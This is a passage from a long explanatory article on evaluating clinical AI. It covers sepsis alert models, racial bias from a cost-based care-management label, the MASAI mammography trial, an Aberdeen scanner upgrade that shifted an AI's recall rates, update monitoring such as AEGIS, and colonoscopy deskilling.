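False alarms are still common. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC of the four sites, 0.92, but only 1.8% of its encounters in the study involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients there, the model would catch about 11 of the 18 with sepsis and raise about 40 false alarms. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but its alerts were correct slightly more often because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

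These figures also treat a whole hospital stay as a single prediction, while staff see repeated scores. According to Wong and colleagues, if an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint on the same version, reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient is counted once and 0.62 when each prediction is counted separately.

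The new label also has weaknesses. Wong and colleagues used a version of Sepsis-3 that counts an infection as suspected only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis is still recorded as not having had it. An alert could also be counted as correct because of the treatment it prompted. If a doctor responds by ordering a culture and antibiotics to be safe, a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason will then meet the definition. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not risen after the switch, which is reassuring, although all four sites had already been using the old model's alerts. Because the developer advises against relying on scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, the study left out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

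Evidence also suggests that Sepsis-3 sets the start of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes from eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the definition. The survey covered only eight cases, and sepsis is easier to spot in a written summary than on a ward. Still, a model that correctly predicts Sepsis-3 two hours ahead could alert clinicians five hours after they would have wanted to start treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) also reports that the revised model's results change with the definition of sepsis.

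By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### A sepsis alert with better reported outcomes

Sepsis alerts may still help patients. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals between 2018 and 2020. It asks the doctor or nurse to record, for each alert, whether they suspect an infection. In a 2022 study, its developers and their colleagues looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. A clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality in this group was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the other 2,657, a relative reduction of 18.7%, or roughly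 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of 18.

This is stronger evidence than an AUC, but the hospitals did not assign anyone at random. The study also compares fast responses to an alert with slow ones, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the system would want a comparison with no alert. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert might have waited more than three hours because the team was small or overwhelmed, which could have harmed the patient with or without TREWS. Doctors may also have been quicker to confirm the obvious cases, which are easier to treat correctly. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, told Freethink that they had tried to control for as many such factors as possible. The 6,877 patients also exclude everyone with sepsis whom the system failed to flag. The result is encouraging and suggests that getting staff to respond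 matters at least as much as a few points of AUC, but it does not establish how many lives the system saved.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Proxy labels can also go wrong in tools that don't raise alarms on a ward. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated needs dedicated nurses and extra doctor's appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one tool's scores, inputs and label for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Outsiders rarely get this much access to a commercial product.

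The hospital automatically selected patients whose score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, higher blood pressure and more severe kidney disease. These measurements matter because the count of illnesses includes only diagnosed ones. People who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses, so the count probably understates the gap.

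The racial disparity came from the software's label, although race was not an input. Developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. They do on average, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose two people both have diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys. One sees specialists regularly, and their care costs $9,000 a year. The other has no car, cannot take time off work and has little trust in hospitals, and their care costs $7,200. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the second person as less needy.

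Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss poverty, transport, discrimination and distrust as possible causes, and cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was also Black. They could not determine how much each cause contributes. Any of them would lower spending without lowering need, so the software would make the same kind of error whichever was responsible.

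An ordinary check for bias would have found almost none, because the scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost for both Black and White patients. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among patients with the highest scores.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those whom the hospital selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure needs some care. The simulation uses each patient's actual number of illnesses, which no model can know in advance. A more realistic guide is what happened when the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the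 label. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model, the results were:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best at what its developers had trained it to predict. The differences in accuracy were modest, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom. A developer comparing the models on accuracy alone could easily have thought that the choice of label hardly mattered.

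Doctors did little to correct the problem either. The software referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%. The doctors may have corrected so little because they saw only their own patients and could not notice a pattern across thousands of scores.

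The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but used a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

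Even a good measure of illness is a proxy here because, as in the radiotherapy example, how ill patients are does not determine how much the programme would help them. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the health systems assume patients with greater needs will benefit more.

The original Epic model and the care score both used labels that record what the health system did, such as treating a patient or billing and paying for care. A model can predict these records accurately without predicting what patients need. Hospitals buy these tools largely to find people whom doctors have overlooked, such as patients whose sepsis nobody suspects or who are too poor or distrustful to come in. The errors are likely to be concentrated among these people, because the records describe them worst.

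## Breast screening: strong trial results, a scanner upgrade and the pressure to deploy

AI that helps radiologists read mammograms, the X-ray images taken in breast screening, has far better evidence behind it than the original Epic sepsis model had. This evidence includes a randomised trial in more than 100,000 women. But a study in Aberdeen found that a routine software upgrade to the X-ray machines can dramatically change such a system's output, and enrolling many patients in a trial is a poor way to rule this out.

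### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. Researchers led by Kristina Lång at Lund University wanted to know whether AI could identify which women's images need a second radiologist. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

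The AI was version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a neural network sold by ScreenPoint Medical. The company trained version 1.7 on more than 200,000 mammograms but keeps the details of the training data secret, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software gives each examination a raw score from 0 to 98 and converts it to a score from 1 to 10. Roughly a tenth of examinations receive each converted score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that in MASAI, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

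The sorting rule explains nearly all the reduction in workload. If 90% of examinations get one reading and 10% get two, 1,000 women need 1,100 readings, compared with 2,000 under double reading. That is a 45% cut, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a measured cut of 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Earlier studies suggest that doctors could have detected only 20% to 30% of them sooner, AuntMinnieEurope reports, which limits how much any reading method can lower the rate.

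The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, compared the two groups after two years of follow-up. The table adds group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the numbers of interval cancers from Lund University.

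| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Does AI reduce interval cancers by 12%?

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that the interval cancer rate with AI could be no more than 20% higher than without it. The observed rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI narrowly passed, since the upper end of the interval, 1.18, is below the limit of 1.20.

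The "12% reduction" in the headlines also comes from the 0.88. AusDoc put it in its title, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states it as a finding of the trial. The confidence interval doesn't support that claim, because it ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The gap is 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women, and if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41). *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues as writing that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

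The same caution applies to the figures for dangerous cancers. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and the control group had 59, which is the source of the "27% fewer" in many reports. Gommers and colleagues present this comparison only descriptively. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but it is easy to misread. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening (29%), but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of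 cancers. Most of the remaining 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer one round earlier may spare a woman harsher treatment, but treating one that would never have troubled her does harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

MASAI is still good evidence that, at these Swedish sites, radiologists with AI support cut their reading by almost half, found more cancers and did not miss many more than radiologists without it. False alarms stayed level too. In the interim analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% for further tests with AI and 2.0% without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

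### The case for deploying now

Waiting for more evidence also carries a risk, because current practice misses cancers. In MASAI's control group, where two radiologists read every mammogram, 26% of the cancers were found only between screenings. The United Kingdom carries out about 2.1 million breast screenings a year, according to Eastern Eye's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*. If AI support added as many detections there as it did in Sweden, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, each year of waiting would delay the detection of roughly 3,000 cancers.

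Radiologists are also scarce. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, as saying that more than a fifth of the UK's breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist, puts the growth in imaging examinations at about 8% a year. Reading 2.1 million examinations twice takes 4.2 million readings, and a 44% cut would remove about 1.8 million of them. Where a clinic cannot find a second radiologist, the alternative to AI support is a late result, so comparing the AI with prompt double reading understates its value there.

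Few medical AI tools have evidence like this. RSNA, a professional society of radiologists, wrote in 2026 that prospective trials of AI devices were still relatively scarce and that developers had trained most imaging models on past records alone. MASAI measured cancers in women whose care depended on the AI, so most of the objections to the sepsis and pneumonia models don't apply to it. Refusing to act on its results would set a standard that few tools, and little of ordinary medicine, could meet. The trial also kept a radiologist in charge of every reading. Gommers says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results do not support replacing health professionals but could justify using AI to ease the pressure on them.

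Another reason to take delay seriously is that institutions trying to avoid blame will tend to wait too long. If an AI system misses a tumour, doctors may be able to trace the error and newspapers may report it, but no one will ever know which women would have had their tumours found a year earlier with AI. Advocates of language models in clinics and of driverless cars make similar arguments from their own evidence of benefit.

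### Commercial and political pressure

Companies and politicians have their own reasons for wanting AI deployed quickly. In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology AI from 510(k) review, which requires manufacturers to show that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The petition covered software that detects or helps diagnose disease on images, and software that prioritizes scans for doctors to review. Harrison.ai called current policies "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

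RSNA objected that the exemption would let entirely new products, as well as small changes to existing ones, reach patients without review. The American College of Radiology was more accommodating and sent the FDA a list of conditions for any exemption, such as more transparency about the devices and limits on which manufacturers would qualify (AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*).

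The FDA refused the exemption request in April 2026, for reasons that included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after a device is on sale (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). The agency also doubted that a company with one cleared device is necessarily competent to make another (Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). US Health Secretary Alex Azar had earlier made a last-minute proposal to exempt such software permanently, which three radiology and imaging groups opposed after he left office (Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology groups push HHS to reject proposal for permanent de-regulation*).

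In Britain the pressure has come from government. When ministers announced a large trial of AI in breast screening in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to "use AI to repair broken public services". He also said such trials illustrated the impact "we know the technology can have" (Computer Weekly's *NHS launches breast cancer AI trial*), although this one had not yet recruited anyone. When recruitment began in November 2026, the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, was more careful, saying the technology could help "if successful" and needed proper safeguards (NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*).

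So far, neither the United States nor Britain has given in to the pressure. The FDA kept its review, and the British government paid for a trial before any national rollout. Sweden has moved faster, and many of its regions had started to introduce AI support before the final MASAI results were out. Lång described this as "a rather low bar to get started", since a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. That ease appeals to busy clinics, but the trouble in Aberdeen arose in the connection between AI and local equipment.

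### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* summarises a study of a different AI product, Mia, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies. Researchers ran Mia on past mammograms, so its results did not affect any woman's care. The mammograms came from the NHS screening service around Aberdeen, which screened 55,916 eligible women between April 2016 and March 2019.

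Mia scores each examination between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score reaches a threshold, which the manufacturer had set at 0.1117. The manufacturer had trained and tested Mia on images from several makes of X-ray machine, including an older model from the company that made the Aberdeen machines, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the model used in Aberdeen. At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the test set, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had recalled.

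The AI still ranked women with cancer well above most others, with an AUC of 0.95. But nearly all the scores were higher on these machines, so the threshold was too low. This fault does not affect the AUC, which measures only how well the scores rank women with cancer above those without it.

The researchers gave the manufacturer 16,204 of the examinations to choose a local threshold. Using the new threshold, they plotted the share of women Mia would recall on each machine over time. On four machines the share shifted suddenly, on a different date for each. Mia itself had not changed, but the image files recorded each machine's software version, and the shifts matched an upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. A fifth machine, in a mobile unit, never had the upgrade.

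| Share of women recalled, by month | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, with one local threshold | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First radiologist | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The recall rate had roughly tripled. To correct this, the manufacturer set separate thresholds for images taken before the upgrade (0.2712) and after it (0.4319), which brought Mia's recall rate down to 13.0%. With these thresholds, Mia would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening in the test set, compared with 261 for the first radiologist, and would also have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers. A later study in the same region, after this tuning, found 11 additional cancers with Mia's help, an increase of 10.4%.

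A person looking at the mammograms would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have altered the images, but radiologists judge shapes and textures and easily adjust to a slightly different contrast. The first radiologist's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it. A neural network calculates its score from the pixel values, so a small change across millions of pixels can change the score even when the picture looks the same. Nobody established which enhancement caused the problem. There was no error message, and each score was plausible because some women do have suspicious mammograms. The fault was visible only in the monthly totals for each machine. In the total for the whole service, it would have looked like a gradual rise because the machines were upgraded at different times.

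In live use, though, staff would soon have noticed that a third of women were being flagged. If an upgrade instead lowered the scores in a programme that sorts examinations as MASAI did, the fault would be much harder to notice. More women with cancer would score 9 or less, and only one radiologist would read their images. The software's marks on suspicious areas depend on the same analysis, so they might become weaker too. The radiologists would have less work and fewer alarms, as the programme intended when it bought the AI. The missed cancers would be discovered one by one over the next two or three years.

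### Counting women or counting sites

The usual way to estimate how common a harm could be if it never appeared in MASAI is the rule of three, which also gave the limit of one in 1,000 for a model with no dangerous errors in 3,000 test cases. If each woman has the same chance p of suffering the harm, the chance that none of n women suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. MASAI's AI group had 53,043 women, so a harm never seen in it could still affect up to about 57 women per million screened.

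Many people would accept that limit in return for earlier diagnosis, but the calculation assumes that each woman is a separate test of whether the harm occurs. That assumption is wrong for a common-cause failure, such as the AI performing badly after a scanner software update. If a site never installs the update, screening 13,000 women there provides no more information about its effects than screening one. The strength of the evidence about such failures depends on how many sites, machines and software versions the researchers tried. MASAI tested one version of one AI product at four sites, using mammography machines from a single manufacturer.

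For such small numbers 3/n is too crude, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is no harder to use:

| Tried without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 53,043 women | 0.0057% of women |
| 30 centres | 9.5% of centres |
| 4 sites | 53% of sites |
| 1 make of machine | 95% of makes |

The right-hand column gives limits, not estimates, and there is good reason to doubt that Transpara fails at half of all sites. The company trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines, and researchers in Norway and Germany have also studied it. The sites in the trial may also have gone through software upgrades without trouble, which would raise the count. Still, MASAI's large size adds almost nothing to the evidence on this risk. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast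 radiologist in Barcelona, who praises the trial but lists the single country, AI system and type of machine among its limitations.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a shared failure

Whether to wait depends on how the cancers missed during a delay compare with the harm from deploying a faulty system. As a rough estimate, a programme that screens a million women a year, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, would find about 5,000 cancers a year at the detection rate of MASAI's control group. If AI support helped as much as it did in MASAI, it would find 1,400 more. The comparison also assumes that a year of further testing would expose any serious shared fault, and that without the testing the fault would affect every centre for a year before anyone noticed.

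If the fault makes the AI give every mammogram a low score, only one radiologist will read each mammogram, with no useful marks from the AI. In Aberdeen, the first radiologist alone caught 86% of the cancers that screening found. If that applies here, the programme would miss about 14% of its 5,000 cancers, or 700. The low scores could also reassure radiologists so much that they miss half, or 2,500, though that figure is a pessimistic guess and doesn't come from a study.

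If p is the chance of the fault, deploying now and waiting have the same expected value when p × loss = (1 − p) × gain, or p = gain/(gain + loss). This break-even value also depends on what counts as a gain. Someone who values early detection would count all 1,400 extra cancers detected, while someone worried about overtreatment might count only the interval cancers avoided, about 210 per million on MASAI's central estimate. The second person might still assume that every cancer missed because of the fault does harm.

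| Cancers missed because of the fault | Break-even chance, counting all 1,400 | Break-even chance, counting only 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 67% | 23% |
| 2,500 | 36% | 8% |

Waiting is better only if the chance of a programme-wide fault is higher than the figure in the table. Three of the four figures are above 20%, which seems too high for a product with Transpara's record, so on most of these assumptions the programme should go ahead. A chance above the fourth figure, 8%, is harder to rule out. The estimate of 210 fewer interval cancers per million is also uncertain, since the trial's confidence interval runs from 700 fewer to 280 more. If AI prevents none, and interval cancers are the only health benefit counted, deploying early saves only radiologists' time.

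The weakest assumption is that waiting would expose the fault. If nobody tests the software on other machines or through an upgrade during that year, the delay does just as much harm and reveals nothing. How long the fault lasts also matters a great deal. If staff noticed it after a month and switched the AI off for the rest of the year, the losses would fall to about 58 and 208 cancers, and the lowest figure in the table would rise from 8% to 50%. Good monitoring could therefore help patients more than delay, and introducing the AI at a few centres first would limit the losses further.

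### Monitoring changes in software

Ordinary incident reporting is unlikely to catch such a fault within a month, because a report needs an identifiable incident and there was none in Aberdeen. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 adverse event reports to the FDA on AI devices. The review concluded that the reporting system was not adequate for judging the devices' safety, partly because a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event.

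Counting cancers is also slow. A centre that screens 2,000 women a month finds about ten cancers, so a 14% drop would be lost in normal variation. The centre would need roughly 200 expected cancers, or about 20 months of screening, to detect such a drop. But the AI's scores are available immediately. If a tenth of examinations normally score 10, the centre should see about 200 of them a month, and the total would usually fall between 173 and 227. If a scanner upgrade halved it to 100, a simple tally for each machine would show the change within days. The tally would not show whether the AI had become worse, but staff would know to check.

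New versions of the AI need a different check. In Britain, the PERFORMS quality scheme regularly tests the people who read mammograms on sets of difficult cases with known outcomes. Researchers ran two successive versions of Lunit Insight MMG, another commercial product, on 600 of these cases. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference small enough to be chance. Such a test takes far less time than a trial, and the results can be compared with those of more than 1,200 human readers. It would not have helped in Aberdeen, because the test images are fixed and an unchanged AI gets the same result on them however much the local scanners have changed.

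An upgrade can also improve results on average but worsen them in individual cases. A Norwegian team compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on 117,709 past examinations, AuntMinnieEurope reports. Among 737 cancers found at screening, the share with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, 58 of these cancers would have been read by two radiologists instead of one, but 11 would have been read by one instead of two. Both radiologists had considered three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious. Among 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 fell below it. The newer version looks better overall, but hospitals that install it are using software that was not tested in MASAI.

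The most systematic proposal is AEGIS, a set of rules for approving updates and monitoring models in use, developed by Afdideh and colleagues at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet. It appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026, according to Newsbeast. AEGIS tests every new version of a model on the same held-out cases. Preset rules then determine whether the new version is approved, approved with extra monitoring, sent to clinicians for review or rejected. AEGIS also raises an alarm if the version already in use does badly on recent data or if those data have changed a great deal. The alarm is independent of the decision on the new version, so AEGIS can reject an update and at the same time warn that the current version is unsafe.

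Afdideh and colleagues tried AEGIS on a sepsis model and on software that outlines brain tumours, but not on mammograms. In the sepsis test they retrained the model over 11 rounds and deliberately damaged some of the data. When they added patients from a second hospital, AEGIS approved the new version with extra monitoring. When they corrupted 25,000 records, sensitivity fell to 43%, and AEGIS rejected the new version and raised the alarm. The researchers designed the damage to show that the rules can produce each outcome, and they describe their thresholds as illustrative. One result in the March preprint is also hard to reconcile with the rules. AEGIS sent a version with a sensitivity of 70.2% to clinical review because it was more than 1.5 points below the reference of 72.3%, but in the next round it approved a version with 69.7%.

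AEGIS would have caught the Aberdeen fault only if someone had chosen the right thing to measure. In the sepsis test, the alarm for changed data compared 34 recorded facts about the patients. A mammogram has no such list, and facts such as the women's ages would have looked the same before and after the upgrade. Comparing the AI's own scores before and after the upgrade, separately for each machine, would have revealed the fault. An alarm based on accuracy would have had to wait for confirmed diagnoses.

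### The UK trial

Britain is now testing AI on a larger scale. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in Cambridge on 23 November 2026 and plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three ways of reading mammograms: standard double reading, reading in which AI replaces the second reader, and reading in which AI sorts examinations for one or two readers, much as in MASAI. The researchers randomly assign each clinic day to one of the three.

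EDITH addresses several of MASAI's gaps. Each centre gets one of four AI products at random, all of which the researchers have already tested for accuracy, and a separate study will compare the products on each make of X-ray machine. The researchers also plan to record AI failures and develop a monitoring method for national use. When a centre joins, two experts read the mammograms as usual for a short period while staff check that the AI is working as expected, according to University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). This check should expose a badly set threshold, like the one in Aberdeen, before the trial proper begins.

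The design should also help reveal problems after later scanner upgrades, though the researchers chose it for other reasons. All three methods run on the same machines in the same weeks, so if new scanner software disturbed the AI, recall rates would change on AI days and stay level on standard days. An ordinary clinic lacks this comparison. But dividing 30 centres among four products leaves only seven or eight for each. If one product ran at eight centres without a shared failure, the formula above would still allow a failure rate of up to 31% of centres.

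The comparison of products on different machines comes towards the end of the trial. Enrolment runs until November 2028, and the final analysis needs either a second screening for every woman or more than three years of follow-up. Results on interval cancers are therefore unlikely before late 2031. By then the manufacturers will probably have replaced the versions tested, and hospitals will have to judge how far the results apply to the software they can buy.

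## Colonoscopy: when doctors lose the skill that was the backup

A scanner upgrade in Aberdeen disrupted an AI system that had not itself changed. In colonoscopy, the doctor's skill may change instead. A Polish study found that experienced doctors detected fewer growths when working without AI after they had started using it on other days, though later studies in Norway and Japan did not find a decline.

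During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that the doctor can usually remove on the spot. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that examined the same patients twice and found that doctors missed 26% of adenomas. AI detection systems analyse the video during the procedure and mark anything that looks like a growth, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

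The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. According to Shinozaki and colleagues, each extra percentage point in a doctor's rate is associated with about 3% fewer interval cancers among that doctor's patients.

### Detection with the AI on and off

There is strong evidence that AI raises adenoma detection while it is switched on. Shinozaki and colleagues combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients, and the detection rate was higher with AI in 42 of the trials. With ENDO-AID, the product that the Polish centres used, the rate was 1.26 times the rate without AI (95% credible interval 1.14 to 1.40). At that ratio, a doctor who normally finds adenomas in 25% of patients would find them in about 31.5%.

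In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the periods about three months before and three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The comparison left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

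| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. If the estimate of 3% per point also holds when the rate falls, patients examined without AI would have about 20% more interval cancers.

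Both the gain and the loss may matter less than they appear to, because they seem to consist largely of small adenomas. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and in Poland the number found per colonoscopy did not change. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found that most of the extra adenomas detected with AI were tiny. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review.

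Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the same doctors also treat the comparison group, and using AI may have made them worse without it. Someone who saw only the last two rows of the table would conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, but the rate with AI was still lower than the doctors' earlier rate without it.

This cannot be the whole explanation. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues (2026) assigned AI at random to whole facilities for US veterans, so most doctors in the comparison group had no AI to get used to. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection rose by 4 points at the facilities with AI and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma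 detection in VA network, study finds*.

### Other explanations for the Polish drop

The doctors were much busier after the AI arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered detection. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors had hurried.

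A heavier workload would also have lowered detection on days with AI, when doctors found adenomas in a surprisingly low 25.3% of patients. If they had kept their old rate of 28.4% and ENDO-AID had helped as much as it did in the trials, they would have found adenomas in about 36%. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine, could also explain the low rate with AI if doctors searched less carefully on all days. But the low rate is no reason to prefer deskilling to a heavier workload as the explanation.

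Differences between the patients explain less of the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Some differences could remain, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women may have had an unusually good three months before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues similarly note that the centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls. Unusually high starting rates could explain why some groups fell more than others, but they explain the overall drop less well, because the researchers did not select doctors for their high rates.

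Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". If the AI reliably finds growths, doctors can spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to remove. That would be sensible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors did these other things better, and their detection rate with AI is no evidence that they did.

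Budzyń and two co-authors say in their published reply that they designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials must now establish whether the effect is real.

### Studies in Norway and Japan

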